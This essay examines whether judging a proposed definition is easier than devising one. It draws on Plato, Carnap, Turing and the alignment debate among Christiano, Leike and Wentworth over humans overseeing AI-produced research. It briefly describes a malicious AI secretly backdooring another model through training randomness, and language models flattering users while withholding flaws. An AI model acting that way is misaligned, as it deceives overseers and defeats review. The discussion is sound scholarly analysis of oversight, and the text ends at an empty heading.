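# Whether Evaluating a Proposed Definition Is Easier Than Producing One

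## What it means to produce a definition and to evaluate one

A definition states what a word means, or what it ought to mean for some purpose. To produce one is to devise a definition good enough for its purpose, whether or not its author can show that it is good. To evaluate one is to judge a definition that someone else has proposed. Book I of Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, contains examples of both. Cephalus, a rich old man, tells Socrates that the chief benefit of money is that it lets a decent person die without having cheated anyone or left a debt unpaid. Socrates treats this as a definition of justice, on which to be just is to tell the truth and give back what one has received. He then objects that if a friend lent you weapons while sane, went mad, and asked for them back, returning them would not be just. Cephalus agrees at once.

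The exchange takes a few lines and makes evaluating look much easier than producing. Polemarchus proposes a replacement and repairs it more than once, but the group still ends up without a definition of justice. Another guest, the sophist Thrasymachus, then complains that Socrates only refutes other people because he has noticed that it is "easier to ask questions than to answer them". It is hard to settle in general whether Thrasymachus was right, because people want different things from a definition and from the person who judges it.

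### What the definition is for

Some definitions report how people use a word. Hitchcock's *Definition*, a practical guide to constructing and evaluating definitions, treats such a definition as a hypothesis about what people have meant by the word. The main evidence is what they have said and written, which dictionary makers now collect in databases of billions of words. If the definition conflicts with this evidence, it is wrong.

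Other definitions are stipulative, which means the author gives a word a meaning without making any claim about how it was used before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", a word invented to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. A critic can't object that raimexes are not really rational, but can object that the wording is ambiguous, or that the author didn't need the word or had no authority to fix its meaning for others.

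The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a purpose better. An explication keeps some central uses of the old word and sets new rules for the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* uses the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet" as a simple example. Under that definition, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets. Someone who objected that people had always called Pluto a planet would have been right about usage but would not have shown anything wrong with the definition.

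So the same mismatch can refute one definition and not matter for another. The case of the mad friend counts against Cephalus's definition because he and Socrates are trying to say what justice is, and both are sure that handing over the weapons would be unjust. If Cephalus had only been stipulating a technical term for use in contracts, he could have ignored the case. Someone who defines a contested word may also be doing what Hitchcock calls advocating. A person who insists that marriage is by definition a union between a man and a woman may be reporting usage, taking a side in a dispute, or both. Two judges can then disagree about a definition simply because they differ on what the person offering it was trying to do.

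### Carnap's four requirements

Carnap gave his fullest account of explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides the procedure into two steps. The author first makes the old concept as clear as informal means allow, for instance by describing cases to which it plainly does or does not apply, and then gives explicit rules for the new one. Carnap asked four things of the result:

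- Similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one in most of the contexts that matter, though Carnap allowed considerable differences.
- Exactness: the new concept has explicit rules of use and is more precise than the old one.
- Fruitfulness: people can state many laws or other general truths with it.
- Simplicity: its rules, and the laws that contain it, are simple. This requirement serves only to choose between candidates that already do well on the others.

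These requirements can conflict. Zoologists got a more fruitful concept of fish by excluding whales, which everyday speech had counted as fish, but the new concept was less similar to the old one. The requirements also differ in how soon anyone can check them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, adds that all four are matters of degree and that no explication is the correct one, only better or worse than its rivals for a given purpose.

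Occasionally a definition's purpose is to meet a single condition, and then evaluating it is straightforward. Mathematicians want the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ to obey one principle, that ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ exactly when x = u and y = v. Set theory defines the pair as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. To check this definition, we suppose that {{x}, {x, y}} = {{u}, {u, v}}. If x and y differ, the left side contains one set with a single member and one set with two members. The right side must contain the same sets, so {u} = {x} and {u, v} = {x, y}, which gives u = x and v = y. If x and y are the same, the left side is {{x}}, so u and v must both equal x. The other direction is immediate. The definition also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which nothing in the ordinary idea of a pair suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that this is no objection, because the definition does the job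 that mathematicians need it to do.

### How a definition can be defective

The most familiar defects concern which cases a definition covers. A definition is too broad if it includes something it should exclude, and too narrow if it excludes something it should include. Either kind of case is a counterexample. Hitchcock illustrates this with the word "house". "A building designed for people to live in" is too broad because it includes apartment buildings, while "a building designed for a single family" is too narrow because it excludes duplexes. A definition can also have both faults. Defining "clock" as "a timepiece with moving parts that is not designed to be worn" excludes digital clocks and includes pocket watches.

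How widely a judge must search for counterexamples depends on how much the definition is supposed to guarantee. Philosophers distinguish a definition with no actual counterexamples from one with no possible counterexamples. "The first President of the United States" picks out only George Washington, but someone else could have held the office first, so the description meets only the weaker standard. Socrates holds Cephalus to the stronger one. His counterexample, a man who lends out weapons and then loses his mind, works even if no such case ever occurred.

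A definition is circular if nobody could understand it without already understanding the word it defines. A definition can repeat the word without being circular. For example, Hitchcock defines a person's ancestors as the person's parents, the parents of any ancestor, and nobody else. This definition uses the word "ancestor", but a reader who did not know the word could still work out exactly whom it covers, one generation at a time.

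Inconsistency is worse, since an inconsistent definition leads to contradictions. Suppose someone defines a number x as "G" when x is greater than y and less than 10, but never says what y is. The formula looks fine, and the undefined y is its only fault, but 5 is G if y is 1 and not G if y is 7.

A definition may also be impossible to apply because no observation would settle whether a case falls under it. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the property that such a definition lacks "operationalizability". Finally, a definition can cover the right cases and still be useless for its purpose. "A colourless, odourless liquid that falls as rain" will do for someone learning the word "water", but a chemist can do very little with it. The definition of water as H₂O, by contrast, allows a chemist to work out that burning methane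 produces water.

Some of these faults matter more than others. Hitchcock defends "algorithm means recipe" as adequate for many purposes, and thinks a single counterexample is not enough to reject such a rough synonym. Many ordinary words are vague, and a definition that is vague in the same places is not defective for that reason. A judge therefore has to decide both whether a defect exists and whether it is serious for the intended use.

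### Ranking, refuting and certifying

"Evaluating" covers three tasks. Ranking is saying which of two proposed definitions is better. Refuting is showing that a definition has at least one serious defect. Certifying is establishing that it has no serious defect for its intended use. People often confuse these tasks, and the rest of Socrates' conversation with Polemarchus illustrates why they should not.

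After Socrates refutes Cephalus's definition, Polemarchus offers the poet Simonides's saying that it is just to give each person his due. Socrates returns to the example of the madman, whose weapons are in a sense due to him but should not be returned. Polemarchus answers that friends owe each other some good and no harm, while enemies owe each other harm. The new definition handles the case that refuted Cephalus, because giving the mad friend his weapons would harm him.

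The refutation of Cephalus leaves open whether the new definition is better overall. The new definition adds a duty to harm one's enemies, which Socrates attacks. He argues that people misjudge who their friends are, so following the definition would sometimes mean helping bad people and harming good ones. Polemarchus then amends it by defining a friend as someone who both seems good and is good. A judge would be right to rank this version above the previous one, but it still fails. Socrates argues that harming people makes them less just and that justice cannot make people unjust, and Polemarchus concedes.

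Nobody in the conversation certifies a definition, although several people come close to talking as if they had. Cephalus had presumably been content with his idea of justice for most of a long life, and Polemarchus begins by declaring that Simonides "speaks well". One case is enough to refute a definition, but certifying it means ruling out serious trouble in every case that matters, including cases no one has thought of yet. Hitchcock asks the judge of a reportive definition to make a competent and sincere effort to find both opposing evidence and rival definitions. Such a search can justify a good deal of confidence, but it rarely amounts to proof in the way the argument about ordered pairs does.

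Someone looking for a fault can easily miss it, as Carnap's own work shows. In the book where he laid down the requirements for a good explication, he also wanted an exact replacement for the idea that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. The word has two meanings. Evidence E might make a hypothesis H probable, so that P(H | E), the probability of H given E, exceeds some fixed threshold. Or E might make H more probable than it was before, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). A clue that raises a suspect's probability of guilt from 1% to 10% confirms guilt in the second sense, but 10% is far below any sensible threshold for the first. If one mixes the two senses, apparently harmless assumptions lead to the absurd result that every hypothesis confirms every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap admitted in the preface to the second edition, in 1962, that parts of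 the first had failed to keep the two senses properly apart.

Someone trying to refute a definition can mistake a clever objection for a sound one. Socrates argues that whoever is good at guarding money is also good at stealing it, so the just man must be a kind of thief. Polemarchus protests that he no longer knows what he meant. Plato's translator Paul Shorey notes that the fallacy is deliberate. The argument confused Polemarchus without exposing a flaw in his definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models attack and repair definitions of everyday concepts. One definition required neighbours to live in "close proximity", and a model objected that a rural family's nearest neighbour may live two miles away. The human judges rejected the objection because two miles can be close in the countryside.

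### What "easier" can mean

Saying that evaluating a definition is easier than producing one might mean that it takes less time, takes less skill, or leads to fewer errors. These don't always go together. A judge who approves every definition is very quick and needs no training, but accepts every bad one. Comparisons of time or skill therefore mean little unless the error rate is roughly constant, counting both bad definitions accepted and good ones rejected. Evaluation can also take a long time, as it did for the two experts who judged largely AI-written specifications of contested concepts for Agarwal and colleagues and spent about 15 hours each.

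Skill is the sense of "easier" that matters most when the judge could not have written the definition. In the Cephalus story, both men were evaluating, but Socrates had to think of the madman, while Cephalus only had to see that the case, once described, refuted the definition. What Cephalus did plainly took less skill than devising a good definition of justice. It is much less obvious that what Socrates did took less skill, and without him the definition would have stood.

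The difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and checking someone else's is usually called the generation–verification gap. The gap is large for a Sudoku puzzle, because anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two. Drucker and Mahowald mention a related "generator-discriminator gap" as the likely reason for the success of systems in which one AI model makes a proposal and another criticises it. It is safer not to assume a single gap for definitions. Refuting a bad definition might be far easier than producing a good one, while certifying a good one might be harder, since an author can produce a sound definition without being able to show that it is sound.

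The size of the gap matters because AI systems now propose definitions and people must decide whether to accept them. Suppose a company asks a model to define hate speech, a reviewer approves the definition, and the company uses it to instruct another model that labels millions of posts. Any serious defect the reviewer missed will affect those labels. If judging a definition takes much less skill than devising one, an ordinary competent person can review it, and the arrangement can keep working even as models become better than people at writing definitions. If judging takes as much skill or more, the reviewer's approval adds little. Approving a definition for use is also closer to certifying it than to refuting it, so a reviewer who can recognise a case the definition gets wrong as readily as Cephalus did may still be unable to do the job.

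## The view that evaluating is easier

In the *Republic*, Thrasymachus complains that Socrates attacks other people's answers and gives none of his own. In the *Theaetetus*, a later dialogue about what knowledge is, Socrates admits this. He tells Theaetetus that he practises his mother's trade, midwifery, on men's minds. He says he is "sterile in point of wisdom", but can help others give birth to ideas and test whether an idea is genuine or a mere image. He calls this test the greatest part of his art. Burnyeat (2012), in *Socratic midwifery, Platonic inspiration*, points out that ordinary midwives perform no comparable test, and argues that Plato made up the comparison himself.

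On this account a person can judge definitions well without being able to devise any. But in the same passage Socrates says that the goddess Artemis gave midwifery to women past childbearing age and not to barren women, because people can't master an art that deals with things they have never experienced. By that rule Socrates, who says he has never given birth to an idea, shouldn't be able to judge anyone else's. An anonymous ancient commentator inferred that he must once have been fertile. Burnyeat thinks the text rules this out, and prefers an older suggestion that Plato either dropped the point or meant to hint that Socrates had a superhuman skill.

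The dialogue also suggests how much work testing a definition takes. Theaetetus proposes in one sentence that knowledge is perception. Socrates prepares to test this, but stops and spends about nine pages working out what it commits Theaetetus to before he starts looking for faults. By the end the two have rejected three definitions of knowledge and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* notes, they put nothing in their place.

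Socrates does approve one definition, early on and without hesitation. Theaetetus and a friend wanted a single description that covered the square roots of 3, 5 and similar numbers. They called a whole number "square" if it is the product of two equal factors and "oblong" if it isn't, and defined a surd as the side of a square whose area is an oblong number. Theaetetus says he can't do the same for knowledge.

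The modern version of the view comes mainly from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some alignment researchers hope to hand much of their work to AI systems, which would require people to judge research they didn't do. Two of these researchers, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, have argued that this is feasible because judging work is easier than producing it. Neither was writing mainly about definitions, but their argument rests on four premises, some of which apply to definitions better than others.

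### Premise 1: people already judge work they could not produce

Christiano argues from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and people can tell that a piece of software is useful to them far more easily than they could write it. He thinks the same holds for ideas. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new concept without being able to come up with one, and in mathematics and physics it is much easier to recognise a robust formulation of a concept than to find it. He extends the claim to philosophy, particularly when authors have to supply convincing reasons, but grants that other people's intuitions differ there.

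In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike, then at OpenAI, compared the time it takes to write a paper with the time it takes to review one. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers who spend three hours each take 12 hours in total. Despite the shorter time, separate committees that judged the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

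The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the conference rejects most submissions. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would both accept 6.25% and both reject 56.25%, for a total agreement of 62.5%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. With these acceptance rates, 77% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.39. The committees' decisions clearly depended partly on the papers themselves, but both committees could have been wrong about papers they agreed on.

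John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the everyday evidence is misleading. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers the things in his house, such as his keyboard, desk and refrigerator, and predicts that careful research would find problems with most of them that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix problems that buyers don't notice. A badly arranged desk, for instance, gives its owner a sore neck hours later, and the owner may never connect the two. Leike also concedes that buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in the pills without laboratory equipment, and that many pills don't contain what the label promises.

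The usual reply is that hidden faults show that judging is imperfect, not that it is harder than making. Someone with a mediocre refrigerator would be unlikely to build a better one. This seems right about which task is easier, but it is less reassuring about definitions. A reviewer who has to approve a definition of hate speech needs to know whether it is good enough to use, and it may not be, even if the reviewer would have written a worse one.

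The difference in difficulty between producing and evaluating may also be smaller for definitions. Most of the work behind a refrigerator or a machine-learning paper goes into building and running things. A definition is often only a sentence or two long, and much of the work of writing one is testing drafts against cases, which a judge must also do. The judge still has the advantage of testing only one draft, while the author may have tested dozens.

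### Premise 2: a correct claim that something is flawed is easy to check

Christiano accepts that flaws can be very hard to find. Someone who hides a security hole in a program can put all their effort into one spot, while a defender has to watch the whole program. But he says that once somebody correctly points out the hole, it is usually easy to confirm. His evidence includes a contest in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. Laypeople can recognise the tricks fairly quickly when someone explains them. Christiano asked his critics for attacks that stay hard to recognise even after an explanation, and said he hadn't seen any.

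If this is right, a judge doesn't need to be good at finding flaws, because other people or AI systems can find them and the judge only has to confirm what they report. Definitions seem well suited to this division of labour, since a counterexample is often a single case that takes a sentence to describe. In Plato's Republic, for example, Cephalus agrees that justice isn't simply telling the truth and returning what one owes once Socrates describes a friend who has gone mad and asks for his weapons back.

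Wentworth replied that the lack of known exceptions proves little. If some flaws are hard to confirm even when a critic points them out, people will mostly fail to confirm them and won't count them as exceptions. He mentioned juries, which hear each side attack the other's case and still have a reputation for getting things wrong. Christiano answered that one can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how common they are, without having to look for flaws that are impossible to confirm. In software, if Alice says that a program has a security hole and Bob can't follow her reasoning, she can settle the dispute by breaking in.

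Alice's way out works for some faults in definitions. A critic who says that a definition leads to a contradiction can write out the steps, and anyone who knows a little logic can follow them. A critic who offers a counterexample often can't do anything equivalent. Suppose Cephalus had answered that returning the weapons would be just, although very unwise. Socrates could have argued with him, but couldn't have proved his point the way Alice can. A case refutes a definition only for a judge who accepts the critic's verdict on it, and experiments can measure how often people do.

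Confirming flaws one at a time also does not show that a definition is correct. Polemarchus could amend his definition after every objection without learning how many objections remained. Defenders of the view can best reply that if able and motivated critics search for a long time and find nothing, this is evidence that little is wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the critics were to find a flaw if there was one, so the difficulty of finding flaws matters even to a judge who never has to look for them.

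### Premise 3: a judge can send back whatever is too hard to judge

A well-known objection to this view is that writing a program that halts is trivial, while no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Christiano answers that a judge doesn't have to be able to assess every program. If the judge asks for a program that halts and gets one he can't assess, he can reject it and ask for another. Christiano compares this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile that arrives is 6.000001 inches tall, the customer doesn't need a more precise ruler, because he can ask for a taller pile.

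A reviewer of definitions can do the same. She can reject a definition of hate speech that has forty clauses, or one that depends on the word "demeaning" without explaining it. This would rule out many bad definitions. But it wouldn't protect her against definitions that are harder to judge than they seem, such as Cephalus's and Theaetetus's, which were both perfectly clear.

Leike raises this problem for proposals designed to deceive. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would see nothing wrong with the training code. Christiano is less worried. He expects that someone could point out such a trick and the judge would then see the mistake, but that requires a critic who can find it. He also argues, using computer hardware as an example, that it is apparently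 much harder to make something that only looks useful than to make something useful.

With definitions, the reverse seems closer to the truth. People who try to write a good definition tend to produce one that only looks good. Polemarchus and Theaetetus were both sincere, and their definitions looked plausible but failed.

A strict reviewer who sends back definitions that are hard to judge may reject good ones along with bad ones. For some concepts, there may be no simpler definition to ask for.

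### Premise 4: a judge does not need to catch everything

Wentworth has also argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. He says almost no one would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that if including an error carried a death sentence, no one would be competent to write papers either. He says people need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud to delegate work.

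The reply is fair when authors and judges have to meet the same standard. But someone certifying a definition has to meet a stricter standard than its author, who doesn't have to show that it is sound. A meaningful chance of detection is also valuable partly because it deters fraud, but most authors of faulty definitions believe in them and so aren't deterred. A moderate detection rate may still be enough where mistakes are easy to correct, such as in a dictionary, where an editor can fix an entry in the next edition.

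It also matters whether different judges miss different things. If each of five independent judges has a 50% chance of spotting a defect, the chance that all five miss it is about 3%. If they share a blind spot, five judges are no better than one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) bases its objection to automated research on shared errors of this sort. It argues that AI research on "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, will contain errors that nobody detects, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Defining a contested concept fits this description of a fuzzy task well.

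Leike has answered a related worry, that AI models will all make the same mistakes. He expects people to keep checking the important results for some time and to adjust their instructions to the models when they notice a recurring error. This would help with the models' shared mistakes when people can see them, but not with mistakes that human judges share.

### How Leike's position has changed

In 2022, Leike planned for AI systems to produce most alignment research while people focused on evaluating it with AI assistance. He argued that as long as evaluating is easier, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over an AI author of similar ability. He didn't claim that evaluating is always easier. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. He also suspected that reviewing code might be harder than rewriting it if the reviewer isn't allowed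 to run it. A reviewer who must approve a definition before anyone has used it is in much the same position. In the same essay, Leike acknowledged that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress, which bears directly on definitions.

In January 2026, Leike, by then at Anthropic, relied on a narrower form of the principle in *Alignment is not solved*. He wrote that people would be able to read and understand the work of an automated researcher of human ability because alignment research is their own field. He also reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team had worked on them for a good part of 2025. He proposed concentrating on areas where researchers can measure progress, and writing and refining scoring rubrics in some of the others. In April, Leike (2026) added on X that most alignment research "is not very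 crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. In other 2026 work on automated research, Anthropic chose problems such as deception by AI models partly because public benchmarks for them already existed.

These later statements support the view most strongly for judges who are experts in the field or have something to measure. A reviewer who could not have written the definition may well have neither the expertise nor anything to measure.

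One of Leike's arguments from 2022 doesn't require either. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it from scratch. The same reasoning applies to definitions. People do adopt definitions they didn't devise, but often for poor reasons. Polemarchus took his first definition of justice from Simonides largely because Simonides was a revered poet. A demanding judge who rejected one definition and then accepted another on its merits would be better evidence, and the history of logic contains such a case.

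### Gödel, Church and Turing

In the early 1930s logicians informally understood an "effective" method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, in a finite number of steps and without any insight. To prove that no effective method could solve a problem, they needed an exact definition. In early 1934 Alonzo Church, at Princeton, proposed defining a function as effectively calculable if it was "λ-definable", which means roughly that a person can get its values by a certain process of repeated substitution.

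Kurt Gödel didn't accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) quotes a letter of 29 November 1935 in which Church told Stephen Kleene that Gödel regarded the proposal "as thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel suggested writing down axioms that stated the generally accepted properties of effective calculability and working from those. Church and Kleene then proved that the λ-definable functions are exactly the recursive functions, a class Gödel had done much to develop, but apparently this didn't persuade him either.

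Alan Turing, working independently in England, published a different definition in 1936. He started from what a human clerk does when calculating by rote. He reduced this to the operations of a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a finite table of instructions. Under this definition, a function is computable if such a machine can compute it.

Turing's definition convinced Gödel. Kleene recalled that Gödel seemed to accept Church's proposal only after Turing's formulation appeared. Nobody knows exactly how long he took, but in a manuscript from the 1930s he already described Turing's analysis as correct "beyond any doubt". He later said that no one who understood the question and knew Turing's definition could choose a different concept. Church, reviewing Turing's paper in 1937, granted that Turing's definition made the match with the ordinary idea of effectiveness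 immediately evident.

This is about as good an example of the view as there is. Gödel had thought hard about the problem without finding a definition that satisfied him, yet he recognised one when Turing produced it. His verdict also came close to certifying the definition. It is easy to show that Turing's definition isn't too broad, because a person could follow the instructions for any of his machines without insight. Showing that it isn't too narrow requires arguing that no clerk could ever calculate by rote something that the machines can't. That argument depends on Turing's analysis of what clerks do, and there is no comparably short proof. The logician Emil Post complained in 1936 that Church, by calling his own proposal a definition, had disguised a hypothesis that needed "continual verification".

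The same history includes a failure of evaluation. Gödel, who was as well qualified to judge as anyone, withheld his acceptance of Church's definition for more than a year and a half, though it was correct. While preparing his paper, Turing proved that his machines compute exactly the λ-definable functions. His definition and Church's therefore cover the same cases for functions of positive integers, the only functions Church had considered.

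Gödel may have been right to reject Church's definition. He called it unsatisfactory, not false, and in 1934 he had no strong reason to believe that it covered every effective method. A cautious judge sends such a proposal back, as Christiano recommends. But Gödel got the missing reason from Turing, who produced another definition and an argument for it, rather than from examining Church's definition more closely. By Gödel's standard, certifying Church's definition was harder than producing it.

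## The view that evaluating is not easier

Those who disagree with Christiano and Leike deny that judging is easier than devising as a general rule, and say it may well not be easier for the work people most want to hand over to AI systems. Most of their arguments are about checking other people's work in general and apply only partly to definitions. Almost nobody argues that judging a definition is always harder than devising one.

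### Programs that halt

In the 1936 paper that convinced Gödel, Turing also proved that no general method can answer certain questions about his machines. In the version that later logicians made standard, the question is whether a given program eventually halts or runs for ever. Suppose a programmer had a checker that always answered this correctly. She could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It would loop for ever if the checker predicted that it would halt, and halt if the checker predicted that it would run for ever. The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

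Wentworth uses this result against the idea that checking is generally easier than finding, since anyone can write a program that halts. He thinks people get this idea from a famous conjecture in computer science, that P ≠ NP. Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. If the conjecture is true, as most computer scientists believe, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. But a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture doesn't cover problems whose solutions are hard to check.

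Wentworth suspects that everyday experience is skewed in the same way. People tend to outsource a job when they can tell whether it was done well, so most of the work they have seen others do for them is of that kind. This is a good reason to distrust a long list of successful delegations, though it doesn't show what the jobs missing from the list are like.

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* pointed out that Wentworth's halting argument compares making one simple thing with checking all possible things, whereas Christiano's claim is about making and checking things of the same complexity. There is also a general argument that checking can't be much harder than solving when a question has a single right answer, since anyone who can solve it can check someone else's answer by working out their own and comparing the two. That argument doesn't carry over to definitions,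 because two good definitions of a word can differ in wording and even in some of the cases they cover. It also doesn't apply to a judge who couldn't have produced a definition.

Christiano's answer, that a judge can send back whatever she can't assess, works for programs because many programs that are easy to assess are also good. A program with no loops always halts, and so does one whose only loop counts down from 100. Some programming languages allow only programs that halt, and people write useful software in them, so a customer who refuses programs she can't assess loses fairly little.

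Evaluating a definition may not be easier than producing one when the concept is contested. Suppose a reviewer wants a definition of hate speech whose consequences she can easily see. The author could define it as any post that contains one of 200 listed slurs. The reviewer would know exactly what the definition covers, and she would see that it is bad, because it includes a victim quoting the abuse she received and excludes a politely worded call to expel a minority from the country. To fix this, the author would have to mention the speaker's purpose, the target or the likely effect, and each addition makes more cases hard to decide. However many revisions the reviewer asks for, she may receive only simple definitions that she can see are bad and subtler ones that she can't be sure are good.

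In another example, Wentworth imagines shopping for the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. An AI system gives him a mathematical proof that one particular refrigerator is the best. He couldn't check the proof, because it would have to start from assumptions about his values, and he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the assumptions are right. Similarly, someone judging a proof that a definition of fairness meets five conditions could follow every step and still not know whether those were the right conditions. By contrast, mathematicians could certify the definition of an ordered pair because they had already agreed on the one condition it had to meet.

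Other commenters replied that the refrigerator has nothing to do with the theory of computation. A halting checker is impossible even though everyone knows exactly what it would have to do, whereas nobody has written down what a refrigerator checker should compute. This seems correct, and it means that the theorem adds little to the case against judging definitions, which depends much more on the lack of a standard.

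### Reports that nothing is missing

Wentworth made a separate argument in the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith was most worried about what he calls conceptual research, which experiments and formal proof can do little to evaluate. Wentworth answered that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. He gave the example of trying to find out how long neurotransmitters, the chemicals nerve cells use to signal to one another, take to be reabsorbed after release. He found published figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds.

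Someone who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, get both numbers again, and perhaps conclude that biology is messy. Wentworth attributed the discrepancy to a false, unstated assumption behind one of the measurements. In Carlsmith's version of the explanation, the chemical may clear from the gap between the cells well before any cell has reabsorbed it. If so, the researchers with the lower figure had measured one thing and called it another, which is a fault of definition. Carlsmith added that once someone proposes this explanation, an experiment can probably test it.

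Wentworth was more concerned about what happens when nobody proposes the key idea. If he asks an AI system whether an analysis is missing one and the system names it, he can usually confirm that it is missing, but if the system replies that the analysis looks good, he has nothing to check. He said this already happens when he describes a theory to a language model, which flatters him without mentioning a confusion at the theory's centre.

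A critic who tries to refute a proposed definition can give the judge a counterexample to consider. If the critic instead certifies the definition by reporting that there are no counterexamples, the judge has nothing to examine.

Still, a clean report is some evidence that a definition is sound. Suppose half of the definitions that reach a reviewer have a serious defect, and that her critic never raises a false alarm but finds only a fraction d of the defective ones. After a clean report, the probability that the definition is defective is (1 − d)/(2 − d). That probability falls from 50% to about 9% if the critic finds 90% of the defective definitions, but only to about 44% if it finds 20%. The clean report looks the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs to know how good the critic is.

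She could find out by planting defects in definitions and counting how many the critic reports. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes a similar exercise for research, in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. Planting defects is probably the best reply to Wentworth, because it turns a report that can't be checked into one with a known error rate. But people can only plant defects they have thought of, and a critic may find most of those while finding very few that nobody has thought of.

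Carlsmith replied differently, saying that as long as an AI system isn't deliberately withholding ideas, developers face much the same problem whenever they want suggestions from it, such as a better neural network design, and they have strong commercial reasons to solve it. Wentworth roughly agreed. But missing a suggestion matters less to a developer than missing a defect does to a reviewer. A design that makes training 10% cheaper is worth having even if the system overlooked a better one, whereas if a reviewer approves a definition, any defects her critic overlooked will still be there when people use it.

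### Meno's question

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno offers Socrates several definitions of virtue, and Socrates refutes them all. Meno then asks (80d) how Socrates can search for something when he doesn't know at all what it is, and how he would know, even if he came across it, that this was the thing he hadn't known.

Suppose someone gives you the correct definition of virtue. To recognise it as correct, it seems you would have to compare it with what virtue is, and if you already knew that, you wouldn't need the definition. If this is right, judging a definition requires all the knowledge needed to produce one.

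Socrates answers with a story that the soul learned everything before birth and only needs reminding. To demonstrate, he draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet, and asks a slave boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, and sees that this gives 16 square feet instead of eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine. Socrates draws a four-foot square made up of four of the original squares, and cuts each of these in half with a diagonal. The four diagonals form a tilted square containing four halves of two square feet each, and the boy agrees that its area is eight.

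The boy recognised an answer that he couldn't have found. But he knew from the start that the square had to have an area of eight, and he could check that by counting. Meno has no comparable test for virtue. The demonstration resolves the paradox for problems that come with a test, but definitions of contested concepts mostly lack one.

A better reply is that knowing what something is comes in degrees. Meno may be unable to define virtue, but he can use the word and reject some bad definitions. When he suggests that virtue is the ability to rule over people, Socrates asks whether that could be the virtue of a slave, and Meno sees at once that it couldn't. A witness may be unable to describe a thief's face and still pick him out of a lineup. Similarly, someone judging a definition may recognise a good one by how well it fits the cases she is already sure of.

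This reply fails if nobody can be sure of any case until they have the definition. Socrates sometimes seems to think so. In the *Euthyphro*, he meets a man who is prosecuting his own father over a labourer's death and is certain that doing so is pious. Socrates asks him for a general account of piety to use as a standard for judging any action. In a 1966 commentary on the dialogue, the philosopher Peter Geach took Socrates to assume that you can't know you are applying a word correctly unless you can give a general criterion for it. Looking for the criterion through examples would then be pointless. Geach called this a fallacy. He argued that people know many things without being able to define the words they use to express them, and that a set of examples is sometimes more useful than a formal definition.

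Scholars disagree about whether Socrates held the thesis. In the first book of the *Republic*, he treats it as settled that returning weapons to a madman is unjust, although nobody present has defined justice. At the end of the same book, he says that as long as he doesn't know what justice is, he will hardly know whether it is a virtue or whether just people are happy. Scholars often reconcile such passages by saying that true beliefs about cases are enough to test a definition, and that only knowledge in a stricter sense requires having one. Others limit the thesis to disputed cases, like Euthyphro's.

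Geach seems right about undisputed cases, and they are enough to refute a definition. Disputed cases are harder to dismiss, because people often want a definition in order to settle them. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know whether it is hate speech when a comedian uses a slur for her own ethnic group can't test a definition against that case. If the reviewer accepts what the definition implies, she is relying on it without being able to check it. She may still have some reason to accept it if the definition classifies all the clear cases correctly, and does so for a reason that extends to the unclear ones. Turing's definition had this kind of support from his analysis of what a clerk does, while a definition that merely fits a list of examples has much less.

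### Definitions written to please the judge

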